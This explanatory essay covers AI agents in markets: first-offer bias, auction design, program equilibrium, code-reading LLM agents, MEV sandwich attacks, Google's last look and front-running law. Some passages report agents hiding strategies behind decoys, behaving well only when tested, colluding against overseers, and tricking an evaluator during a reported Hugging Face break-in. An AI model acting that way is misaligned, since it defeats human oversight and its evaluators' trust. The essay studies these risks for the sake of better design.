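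An agent's own habits can also give faster agents an advantage. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, simulates a market in which some language-model agents shop on behalf of customers and others represent businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant with a particular dish and outdoor seating. It searches a directory, writes to several restaurants, receives offers and pays for one. The customers and restaurants are synthetic, as is a second market for building contractors.

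The agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first, but at least one result falls below that range. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

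A business's place in the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared in different positions, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. Only Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had a strong preference, which was for the last business on the list. The agents could evidently compare options they saw together, but they stopped looking once they had an acceptable offer.

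A customer loses no money by taking the first of several equally good offers, so these percentages don't measure a financial loss. But another of the experiments suggests that the habit can hurt customers. When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a setting that allowed little reasoning, and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers, though longer conversations may also have confused them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the agents couldn't learn from past purchases, so newer agents may do better.

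In a market that rewards acting first, a business may gain more from a faster server than from a better product. A fixed-rule program that sends a standard offer within milliseconds would beat a language-model agent that spends five seconds preparing a better one. An observer that predicted a customer's request from network traffic could have its offer ready before the customer asked.

The remedy is a small batch auction, in which the agent collects offers until a deadline and then chooses the cheapest. Suppose the mover's agent receives offers of £160 after one second, £150 after four and £140 after nine. If it accepts the first, she pays £20 more than if it had waited ten seconds. The agent's developer could enforce the wait in ordinary code and tell every company the deadline in advance, so that replying early would give no advantage. The *Magentic Marketplace* experiments didn't include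 such a rule.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) simulates markets that choose agents by bid instead of speed. Agents bid for the right to answer each request, and the market rewards them according to the quality of the answer. Earlier designs mostly used second-price auctions and similar formats, in which a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the job is worth to it. The paper examines the simpler first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid. Bidders then have a reason to bid less than the job is worth to them, so the job can go to an agent that values it less. For example, if a job is worth 10 to one agent and 9 to another, but they bid 6 and 7, the second agent wins and the market loses 10% of the possible value.

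In simulations based on a large dataset of language models' answers, the losses were often much smaller than the theoretical worst case. This suggests a marketplace can use a simple auction without losing much value. The result covers how well the market matches agents to jobs, not how the auction would perform if some agents could read others' bids before the deadline.

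## The case for leaving agents readable to one another

Hiding an agent's plans keeps rivals from exploiting them, but it also hides them from parties who would cooperate if they could see those plans. In the trust game, for example, Alice lends to Bob only because she can look at his choice first. In a more extreme case, each agent can read the other's entire decision rule. Researchers have proved that such agents can cooperate where agents that see nothing of each other would not. The proofs concern small, idealised programs. Language-model agents have played similar games in a few experiments, without real money at stake.

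### Programs that compare their texts

Suppose two firms' trading agents can each see the other's pending orders. Each agent either leaves the other's orders alone or front-runs them, without knowing which the other will choose, and they meet only once. In each cell, the first number is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's.

| | B leaves A's orders alone | B front-runs A |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves B's orders alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
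| A front-runs B | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Front-running earns each agent more whatever the other does, so both front-run and get 1, although both would prefer 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and game theorists call the two actions "cooperate" and "defect".

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed what happens if the players submit programs instead of actions, and each program receives the other's text before it acts. Suppose both firms submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each firm gets 3. If B's firm submits anything else, A's program defects, and B's firm can get at most 1. The same is true for A's firm, so neither firm can gain by changing its program alone. This makes the pair a *program equilibrium*.

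This works without a court or any future dealings between the firms, because each program responds to a change in the other before acting. But it works only if each firm runs the program it showed. Cooperation isn't guaranteed either. As *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* points out, two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

### Repairing the exact match

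Exact matching is brittle. If B's firm adds a space or renames a variable, both agents defect, even though B's program is otherwise the same. Two firms that wrote their agents separately would almost never produce matching programs.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that examine what another program will do instead of how its text is written. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Other programs can't exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only after proving that they will too.

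It is harder to see what two DUPOCs do when they meet. Each has to prove that the other will cooperate, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. When Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that both searches would fail and both programs would defect. In fact, both cooperate if the programs can search for long enough proofs. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, and avoids the endless regress with a sentence that refers to itself:

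1. Take the sentence "If the programs can prove this sentence, they will cooperate."
2. If the programs can prove that sentence, they can also prove that they will cooperate.
3. A DUPOC that proves the other will cooperate does cooperate. The sentence is therefore true.
4. The first three steps amount to a proof of the sentence. The programs can find that proof, so they cooperate.

The two programs can differ in wording and even in programming language. However, a DUPOC cooperates only if it can find a short proof that the other program will cooperate, so it defects against a program that would cooperate but whose code is too complicated for such a proof.

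A program that trusts others by default can do worse. CUPOD cooperates unless it proves that the other program will defect. By the same reasoning, two CUPODs each prove that the other will defect, so both defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions should move from CUPOD-like to DUPOC-like policies before they reveal their inner workings. They also conjectured that a DUPOC would exploit a CUPOD, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* has since proved this for one system of logic.

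Checking every possible proof takes far too long in practice, because the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that programs can try likely proofs first. If two DUPOCs started with the proof above, they would finish in a fraction of a second.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that uses simulation instead. With a small probability, such as 5%, it cooperates without simulating. Otherwise, it runs the other program with its own text as input and copies the result. The 5% chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. The chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average, when one program cooperates without simulating, and all the others copy it. Always defecting against this program earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20 on average, less than the 3 from cooperating.

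### What language models do with each other's code

A language model's decision rule is spread over billions of numbers that other agents can't usefully read. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore have a model write its strategy as ordinary code, which another model can read and respond to. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner independently developed the same idea and published it first, in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

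Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models understand such code. They gave the models 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless text. The models made more mistakes with programs that choose randomly. Newer models can probably read code better, but an agent that misreads one program in eight could cooperate with some that would exploit it.

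In the main experiment, pairs of Kimi K2 agents wrote programs to play for them in ten successive matches. Each match was either ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs in the table above, or a game in which players collect coins on a grid and lose 2 points when the other player takes one of theirs. Each agent saw the other's previous program before writing a new one, and the programs could read each other's current code during play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to use deception where it helped.

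All three types of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents. The self-interested and deceptive agents moderately exploited the cooperative ones, but the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. In one coin game, a deceptive agent planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move and hide the prediction behind a decoy function. The program it wrote left out the decoy, so a careful reader could have found the prediction step.

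The programs inspected each other's code most in the first match and much less after that, but the agents still adapted to one another between matches. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the strategies after the first match as independent of the opponent's previous program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which types would spread in a large population if successful ones became more common. The purely self-interested agents took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. Letting agents read each other's code therefore doesn't ensure that cooperation wins. The experiment also doesn't show how much reading code contributed to cooperation, because it had no comparison group of agents that couldn't do so, and repeated play can sustain cooperation on its own.

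In a smaller test, closer to a repaired version of exact matching, researchers told agents running on DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, but didn't let them agree on a text. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves over ten games of 20 rounds, though the instructions encouraged cooperation at the start. When both had cooperated in one round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. No agent was trying to exploit another, so the test shows that a model can write such programs but not that they are safe against an attacker.

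Lin and colleagues tested agents with no conflict of interest, so none had a reason to exploit what it read in another's code. In one of their games, both agents receive 11, the best outcome, if both choose the first action, but both lose 30 if one chooses the first action and the other chooses the second. An agent that can't see the other's plan therefore has a reason to avoid the first action. When o4-mini wrote each agent's code in response to the other's, the agents quickly reached the best outcome in this game and two similar ones. They were much less reliable in a harder task where they had to meet on a grid to collect food, and their average performance in it fluctuated and fell in the later stages.

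### How much the other side needs to see

Most real agents can't read each other's code in full. An agent may know only which company made the model behind another agent, or how that agent answered a few test questions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* examines how much information is enough for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

The paper uses eight small fixed programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, and no language models. Each program receives a signal about which of the eight it faces. Transparency is 0 if the signal reveals nothing and 1 if it identifies the opponent exactly. A program cooperates if, given the signal, its opponent is likely enough to be one it would cooperate with.

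If the programs require a probability of 80% and the signal reflects how their opponents behave, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. If the programs require only 50%, a transparency of 0.14 is enough, or 0.07 if the signal reflects the text of the code, but if they require certainty, transparency must be complete.

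These exact thresholds depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, which affects how some of the programs act towards each other. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. The researchers expect more transparency to increase cooperation between advanced language models too, but they haven't tested this.

The paper also proves that some kinds of visibility have no effect. Suppose each player could secretly replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. If neither player randomises, the possible equilibrium outcomes are then the same as if they saw nothing of each other's programs. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test creates this problem, because its test results don't show how it will act when money is at stake.

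### Announcing a trade in advance

Revealing a planned trade can also help a trader whose code nobody reads. Admati and Pfleiderer (1991), in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, analyse traders who announce their orders beforehand. If a pension fund suddenly sells a million shares, buyers may suspect that it knows bad news about the company. An announcement can convince them that the fund only needs cash, and it gives more of them time to prepare. In the model, announcing typically lowers the announcers' trading costs, while other traders may gain or lose.

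*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) describes the danger of others knowing that a trader has to sell. They can sell first, which pushes the price down further, and buy the shares back afterwards. The trader who has to sell then gets less for its shares.

An example shows how the two results fit together. Suppose the price falls by 1 cent for every 100,000 shares sold and rises by 1 cent for every 100,000 bought. If the fund sells its million shares gradually, the price falls by 10 cents and the fund gets an average of 5 cents less per share, a cost of $50,000. If the fund announces the sale and a predator sells 500,000 shares first, the fund starts selling at a price 5 cents lower, and its cost doubles to $100,000. The predator sells at an average of 2.5 cents below the original price and, after the fund finishes, buys back at an average of 12.5 cents below it, for a profit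 of $50,000.

But if the announcement also attracts five times as many buyers, each sale moves the price only a fifth as much. The fund's cost is then $10,000 without the predator and $20,000 with it, both less than the $50,000 cost of selling unannounced.

| | No predator | Predator sells 500,000 shares first |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of buyers | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Five times as many buyers | $10,000 | $20,000 |

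With a predator of this size, announcing the sale benefits the seller if it more than doubles the number of buyers. Which of the two arguments applies therefore depends on whether the announcement brings in enough new buyers before the seller has to trade. A seller that can wait is also safer, because it can cancel the sale, and the predator then has to buy back the shares it sold and makes no profit.

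Being visible usually hurts a swap in a public mempool, because bots have time to attack it while the pool normally gets no deeper. A language-model agent with a large order and no deadline might do better to announce it to many dealers a day ahead. An agent that has to sell within the hour to repay a loan should not announce the sale.

### Letting overseers see what rivals should not

An agent's owner may want to stop a bad purchase before it goes through. An auditor may need to check that the agent stayed within its authority, and a regulator may be looking for signs of manipulation. All three need information that would be valuable to a rival, but they can get it without the pending action being published.

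One option is to disclose the action only to chosen parties. The agent's software encrypts a record of the action with a fresh key, then encrypts that key separately for each permitted reader. The mover, the rental company and an auditor could read the booking request, but the reseller couldn't. This works only if none of the permitted readers leaks the information or trades on it.

An agent could also publish its action after a delay. Many securities markets let dealers postpone reports of very large trades so that others can't trade against them in the meantime. An agent could publish a fingerprint of its action immediately, as in a sealed bid, and the contents a month later. The fingerprint would prevent it from rewriting the record. However, the delay wouldn't hide the agent's habits.

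An agent can also prove that an action obeys a rule without showing the action. Suppose the mover's agent has agreed to pay £180 for a van, and an auditor needs to know only that the price is within her £250 limit. A hash function, the one-way program behind sealed bids, is enough for a simple version:

1. The rental company picks a long random number and hashes it 820 times, once for each pound by which the price is below £1,000. It signs the result and gives the agent the original number.
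2. The agent hashes the number 70 times, once for each pound by which the price is below £250. It sends this result and the company's signed one to the auditor.
3. The auditor hashes the agent's result another 750 times. If the outcome matches the signed result, the price is at most £250.

The auditor doesn't learn the price. If the price were £260, the company would have hashed the number only 740 times, and the agent couldn't find a value that produces the signed result after 750 hashes. The auditor still has to trust the company to state the price honestly. *Zero-knowledge proofs* are more general and can cover more complicated rules. They are useful only if someone can state the rule precisely, which is much easier for a spending limit than for "get good value".

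Of these methods, disclosure to chosen parties is the most developed for agents. Owners can usually read their own agents' logs, and outside investigators sometimes get access after an incident. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved and reasoned when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

Proofs about agents are at an earlier stage. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner present verifiable code as an advantage of their approach, but they didn't formally verify any of it and leave open whether code from language models can be formally verified. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* includes computer-checked proofs of what its programs will do, but those programs are tiny and their code is fully visible.

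### Extortion, one-sided openness and collusion

An agent that responds sensibly to whatever it reads can be extorted. Lin and colleagues note that programs that read each other can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. That includes very unequal outcomes. In the front-running game, suppose A's firm publishes this program: "If the other program always cooperates with me, cooperate 40% of the time. Otherwise, defect." If B's agent accepts, B gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.20 on average and A gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.20. If B's agent refuses, it gets at most 1, so an agent that always picks the best available reply accepts.

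A DUPOC would refuse, because it couldn't prove that A's program will cooperate. If A's firm knows that B's firm uses one, it has no reason to make the threat. But if A's firm has already bound itself to the threat and B's firm has already bound itself to refusing it, each gets only 1. The threat that Fábrega and colleagues describe against shared trading algorithms works similarly.

One-sided openness can be worse than none. Suppose B can read A's program but keeps its own hidden. If A's program cooperates anyway, B can defect and take 5 while A gets 0. A theorem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* implies that, if neither side randomises, B defects in every equilibrium of this game, because A can't see whether B's program cooperates or defects. A then has no reason to cooperate either. One-sided openness works in the trust game because Alice and Bob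 both gain when she lends and he cooperates.

Even when openness benefits both sides, it may harm others. Suppose two rental companies compete for ten customers, and each van costs £60 to provide. If both charge £140, they get five customers each and earn £400. If both charge £200, they earn £700 each. If only one charges £140, it gets all ten customers and earns £800, while the other earns nothing. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and competition normally leads both companies to charge £140. If their pricing agents can read each other, each company can run a program that charges £200 when the other's program text is identical to its own and £140 otherwise. Neither company then gains by cutting its price, and the customers pay £600 more in total. With proof-based programs, the companies wouldn't need to agree on a text.

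The same paper treats cooperation between AI agents as a potential danger because some safety methods rely on one AI system to check another and report misconduct. If both systems benefit from staying silent, cooperation in the model means colluding against their overseers. The paper cites reports that, during the Hugging Face incident, agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. It recommends that designers control how much such agents can learn about one another.

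A marketplace could apply the same principle by letting customers' agents inspect sellers' agents while preventing sellers' agents from reading each other. It would have to verify the identity of any agent requesting access, because a seller's agent could pose as a customer's.

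## Whether those who see an action first can be trusted

Even when a pending action is hidden from the public, a block builder, an exchange or a booking service still has to receive it, and may then be the only observer. In the $50 million swap of March 2026, for example, CoW Swap sent the user's order privately but later found signs that the order had leaked. Researchers have measured how often bots attack private trades on blockchains, and courts have examined how intermediaries handled bids and trades that only they could see. No comparable measurements exist for companies that host language-model agents.

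### Attacks on private trades

Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, looked for sandwich attacks on private Ethereum trades in November and December 2024. They treated a transaction as private if an archive of the mempool had no record of it before it entered a block. They used labels from the tracking service ZeroMEV to search each block for a front-run and a back-run by the same address with someone else's trade in between.

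Researchers found 2,932 attacks on 3,126 private trades. The victims lost about $409,000 in total, and the median loss was $27. One bot, which a public block explorer links to the name Jaredfromsubway, carried out 65% of the attacks.

Private channels still offered a lot of protection. In the same two months, bots sandwiched 123,030 public trades. By the study's counts of all swaps, that is about one in 30 public swaps, compared with one in 2,800 private swaps. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because professional trading bots also use private channels and are poor targets.

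Mancino and Rezzoli call their figures lower bounds, but they also note that any public transaction the archive missed would have been counted as private, which could make the figures too high. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that outages in the archive did cause such errors, and it finds substantially fewer attacks. The dollar amounts are also rough. The largest recorded profit from one attack, $37,965, is nearly fourteen times the largest recorded loss, even though a sandwich bot's profit comes from its victims.

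Heimbach and colleagues studied six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026. On Ethereum, they counted 30,607 attacks by seven bots on private trades. The bots made about $622,000 before fees, or $20 per attack, and similarities in their code and history suggest that one operator controls them all. The count includes attacks spread over several blocks but covers only bots that specialise in private trades, which probably excludes much of Jaredfromsubway's activity.

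### How private trades leak

Builders are the obvious suspects because they can read the private trades they receive. If a builder were leaking or attacking those trades, its blocks should contain more than their share of victims. A builder that did neither and made 20% of blocks should have about 200 of every 1,000 victims, and chance alone would rarely raise that above 230. Heimbach and colleagues found no builder that clearly stood out, although this test would miss a leak that affected all builders equally.

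The placement of the attackers' trades also suggests that builders were not responsible. A builder could have put both trades right next to the victim's, but typically 58 transactions separated the attacker's first trade from the victim's, and 131 separated the victim's from the attacker's second.

Order flow auctions are a more likely source because they show pending trades to many bots. About 63% of the victims' trades appeared in the records of at least one auction, which are incomplete.

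Two auctions that are each safe alone can leak information together. MEV Blocker shows bidders a trade's details but mixes in fake trades and withholds sensitive items such as the slippage limit. MEV-Share publishes selected details with a hashed version of the trade's identifier. A bidder can hash the identifiers from MEV Blocker in the same way and look for matches on MEV-Share. A match proves that the trade is real and may supply details that MEV Blocker left out. Among victims in auction records, 28% appeared in both services.

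Another auction, Blink, shows complete trades to approved bidders, so its protection depends on their honesty. From August 2025 onwards, 86% of the victims that appeared in any auction's records appeared in Blink's. This doesn't prove that an approved bidder attacked them, since the trades may have leaked elsewhere. Interpreting the figure would also require knowing Blink's share of the trades that nobody attacked.

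Many victims had little to gain from an auction. Heimbach and colleagues examined 31,259 cases in which the attacker's first trade was in the same block as the victim's. In 62% of them, they could rule out a profitable back-run in the markets they covered, usually because at least one of the tokens traded in only one active pool. Showing such trades to bidders exposes them with almost no prospect of a refund, so Heimbach and colleagues recommend that auctions withhold them.

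Private trades can also become public by accident. Ethereum sometimes abandons a block that a validator published too late, leaving the block's private trades visible before they have taken effect. Between January 2024 and June 2026, this exposed 56,730 private swaps, and bots sandwiched 2,875 of them, about 5%. When a swap also reappeared in the public mempool, more bots competed for it. The attackers paid 76% of their gross profit in fees, and the median attack earned one cent after fees. When a swap didn't reappear there, they paid only 11%, and the median attack earned $37. An observer with exclusive access to pending trades can therefore keep much more of the profit.

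### What happened when Solana removed suspect validators

The largest losses were on Solana, a blockchain without a public mempool. Senders pass each transaction to a few validators due to add the next blocks. Heimbach and colleagues still counted 28.0 million attacks there by 8,631 bots, which made $383 million in profit before fees.

Until March 2024, when it closed the service, the company Jito let trading bots see transactions on their way to participating validators. In that period, half the attacks occurred in blocks from validators with more than 1.5 times their expected share of attacks. In three rounds between June 2024 and October 2025, the Solana Foundation and two large staking services withdrew support from validators they held responsible for sandwich attacks.

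After the last round of removals, validators with an unusually high share accounted for only 2% of attacks. But attacks still averaged about 20,000 a day, compared with 46,000 after the first round and about 9,000 while Jito's service was open.

Victims are now concentrated among users of certain trading apps. Users of one app, Axiom, have made up more than 37% of victims since the second quarter of 2025, at least 13 times the app's share of trades. That ratio is roughly halved if only attacks with a single victim are counted. Almost all these users' trades carried a marker meant to prevent front-running, but the marker works only on one route to the validators, and most attacks showed no sign of using that route.

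Heimbach and colleagues don't conclude that the apps leaked the trades. The apps' users may simply buy more obscure tokens, whose thin markets are easier to attack. Still, the removals show that disciplining one group of intermediaries doesn't necessarily protect traders whose orders are exposed elsewhere.

### Attacks that needed no dishonest intermediary

Tron, another blockchain, has a public mempool but executes transactions in order of arrival. By Tron's own account, this blocks about 98% of front-running. Heimbach and colleagues still found 38,567 sandwich attacks, spread almost evenly across block producers. The attackers most likely spotted trades early and reached the producers over faster connections.

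Researchers found 1,889 attacks on Base, where only the operator can browse the queue of pending transactions. A software fault that exposed pending transactions probably explains 202 of them, all within 16 days in August 2023. Another 239 took place in early 2025, when a bot apparently predicted its victims' trades. Three wallets spent a similar amount roughly every two minutes, more than 230 times, and the bot traded in the blocks before and after each purchase. This explanation is uncertain because the wallets bought different tokens, and the bot had to identify the next one in advance.

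The bot made money in only 51% of its attempts and earned $206 before fees. Still, this is evidence from a real market that an observer can exploit an automated trader's routine. The victims appear to have been simple scripts, not language-model agents.

Heimbach and colleagues found no persistent attackers on Arbitrum, which also has a single operator and a private queue. This suggests such an operator can keep pending trades private for years, but doesn't guarantee that one will.

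### Google's "last look"

In online advertising, Google both ran auctions and owned an exchange that competed in them. When someone opens a web page, the publisher's software can collect bids for the ad space from several exchanges and pass the highest to an ad server, which chooses the ad. Google's ad server gave that outside bid to Google's own exchange as the minimum price, and the exchange's buyers could decide whether to beat it. The industry called this a "last look".

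Suppose a rival exchange bids $2.00 for a thousand views and a buyer on Google's exchange would pay up to $3.00. With a last look, the buyer can win at $2.01. In a sealed auction, the buyer might have bid $2.50 to be safe, in which case the last look loses the publisher 49 cents. The rival might have been willing to pay $2.40, but it can't raise its bid after Google's exchange has responded. Google ended last looks in 2019.

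In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in eastern Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and unlawfully tied the two products. Her opinion discusses last look as one of the advantages Google's exchange had. The ruling rested on competition law, not on a duty to keep bids confidential.

The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, partly because Google's ad server had given its exchange advance notice of the rival bid it needed to beat. Google said it would appeal against both this decision and the US ruling against it. At the US hearings on remedies in late 2025, the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell the exchange. Google proposed instead to make its products work better with competitors'.

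### The brothers who read the bots' trades

Ethereum's sandwich bots also depend on intermediaries to keep their trades secret. A validator that could read a block before committing to it could rearrange the trades for its own benefit. An intermediary called a relay therefore withholds the contents until the validator signs a promise to publish the block unchanged.

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno got around this protection. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026) describe the scheme:

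1. The brothers ran a validator. When its turn to propose a block was coming up, they placed eight bait purchases in the public mempool. Several bots prepared sandwich attacks on them.
2. The validator signed the block's header, a summary of the block, with two important fields set to zero, which made the block invalid. The relay, Ultrasound, didn't check those fields and released the contents.
3. The brothers assembled a different block. It kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought.
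4. The network accepted the new block. The bots were left holding nearly worthless tokens and lost about $25 million. The brothers' validator paid a penalty of about 1 ETH.

Prosecutors indicted the brothers in May 2024 for wire fraud and conspiracy. Raymond reports in *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist* that the prosecution called the scheme a "high-speed bait-and-switch". The defence called it a legitimate strategy in a very competitive market. The jury couldn't agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. Prosecutors asked for a new trial to start as early as February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025). On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted both brothers of all charges.

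Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement capable of influencing the person who receives it, and Clarke found none. Placing a transaction in the mempool doesn't promise that it will execute, so the bait was not a false statement to the bots. The zeros in the header were false, but they didn't affect what the relay did because it never checked those fields.

Protos' *Code is Law* reports that she called Ethereum a "highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She didn't decide whether the brothers' conduct was moral or whether it broke laws that prosecutors hadn't charged them under. She compared the case with that of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited the trading platform Mango Markets in 2022. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), a judge overturned his wire fraud conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had shown neither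 a material misrepresentation nor a sufficient link to the court's district.

### Who the law binds

Traditional brokers have much clearer duties. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, bans front-running in Rule 5270. A firm that has non-public information about an imminent block trade, generally one of at least 10,000 shares, may not trade the same security or a related one until the information is public or out of date. The rule has exceptions, such as trades that help fill the client's order. Another FINRA rule covers smaller client orders.

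The EU's Market Abuse Regulation treats a client's pending order as inside information for anyone responsible for executing it, if the information is precise, not public, and likely to affect the price significantly. Trading on that information for one's own benefit is insider dealing. The EU's law on crypto-assets has a similar rule for firms that execute clients' orders.

Neither FINRA's rule nor the EU's covers a stranger who reads a public queue. FINRA's rule binds only member firms and their staff, and both rules concern information that isn't public. A builder that receives a private trade is a harder case because it helps execute the trade, but the trader usually has no contract with it and may not know which builder received the order. No court appears to have settled whether such a builder has a broker's duties.

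A company that hosts AI agents usually isn't a broker, so FINRA's rule doesn't apply to it. The EU's ban is wider and covers anyone who has inside information and knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information. A cloud company could well break that law if it saw that a customer's agent was about to buy a large stake in a listed company and bought shares first. But the ban wouldn't apply if the agent were about to book a van or rent computing power, because neither is a financial instrument.

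US fraud law can also protect confidential information. In 1987, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of a *Wall Street Journal* columnist and others who profited from advance knowledge of his columns, because the information belonged to the newspaper. An employee who secretly traded on the plans of customers' agents would be more like the columnist than the Peraire-Bueno brothers, who owed the bots no duty of confidentiality. A platform's written promise of confidentiality would strengthen the case against the employee.

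The nearest equivalent outside finance is competition law. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them. The ban covers only services that the European Commission has designated, and only platforms that compete with their own customers.

### What each safeguard assumes

The table compares five ways to limit abuse by a party that sees actions first.

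| Safeguard | What it assumes | Would it reveal a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Someone can discover and prove a violation | No, but it can punish one |
| Separating routing from trading | The router doesn't tip off an outside trader | Partly, because any trade of its own is suspicious |
| Split keys | Too few key holders collude to read an action early | No |
| Secure hardware | Nobody can read the chip's memory, and its program is safe | No, but users can check which program is running |
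| Audit of logs | The logs are complete, and auditors can match them to trades | Yes, after the fact |

Legal duties can take years to enforce. In 2020, FINRA fined the trading firm Citadel Securities $700,000 for trading ahead of clients between 2012 and 2014. Audits work better when investigators can connect each trade to a person. In 2021 and 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged people over three front-running schemes that it found by analysing trading data. The largest allegedly made nearly $50 million.

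Split keys and secure hardware can prevent an intermediary from reading an action, but only after the agent's software has encrypted it. As Heimbach and colleagues point out, a wallet or trading app can still expose it before then. If Solana's apps are the source of the recent leaks, encryption further along the route would come too late. Unlike sealing a trade completely, secure hardware lets approved bots search for back-runs inside the protected chip, so the owner can still receive a refund.

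An agent's owner can also test an intermediary without access to its logs. Suppose the owner sends 200 similar requests for scarce items, a randomly chosen half through a platform and the rest directly to the sellers. If someone else takes the item first in 12 of the platform requests but only 2 of the direct ones, the difference is probably not due to chance. It wouldn't identify the culprit, who could be another customer of the platform, and the test would miss an intermediary that exploited only a few large orders.

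### Companies that host agents or supply their models

Companies that provide services to AI agents see different parts of a pending action. A marketplace reads the request. A hosting company can see who its customers' agents contact and may be able to read the agents' memory. A model supplier can read an agent's plans as they form, possibly minutes before the agent sends any request, so the supplier may have the longest exposure window. Wallet providers see agents' payments. Ye and colleagues name Coinbase's Agentic Wallets and Circle's Nanopayments as services that agents use to pay.

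There seems to be no public evidence that any of these companies has exploited its customers' pending actions. A company's incentive to do so depends on its other businesses. A model supplier that doesn't trade shares would have to start trading or sell the information to profit from a customer's planned share purchase. A marketplace that also sells its own goods could use customers' requests to set its prices or buy up scarce stock.

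AI companies' published promises about customer data mostly concern uses other than exploiting pending actions. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both told business customers that they didn't train models on their data by default. A company could keep that promise and still act on what it read, although general confidentiality terms may prohibit this. Order flow auctions have a more specific policy of rejecting bids to front-run or sandwich a customer, whatever the price. An agent platform could adopt an equivalent rule that neither it nor its affiliates will trade, book or set prices based on a customer's pending action.

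How far an owner can enforce such a rule depends on where the agent operates. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. If one organisation governs every agent, it can impose controls on all of them. If several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each depends on the others to follow the rules. An open environment has no central authority. The framework creates no legal duties and isn't a government commitment.

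A booking exchange belongs to the shared category, so its members could require it to keep its own agents away from pending requests and to let an outside auditor check its logs. A public mempool is an open environment, so nobody can impose such conditions on every observer. Model suppliers serve agents in all three situations. A customer could negotiate similar terms with its supplier, but those terms wouldn't bind the strangers its agent deals with.
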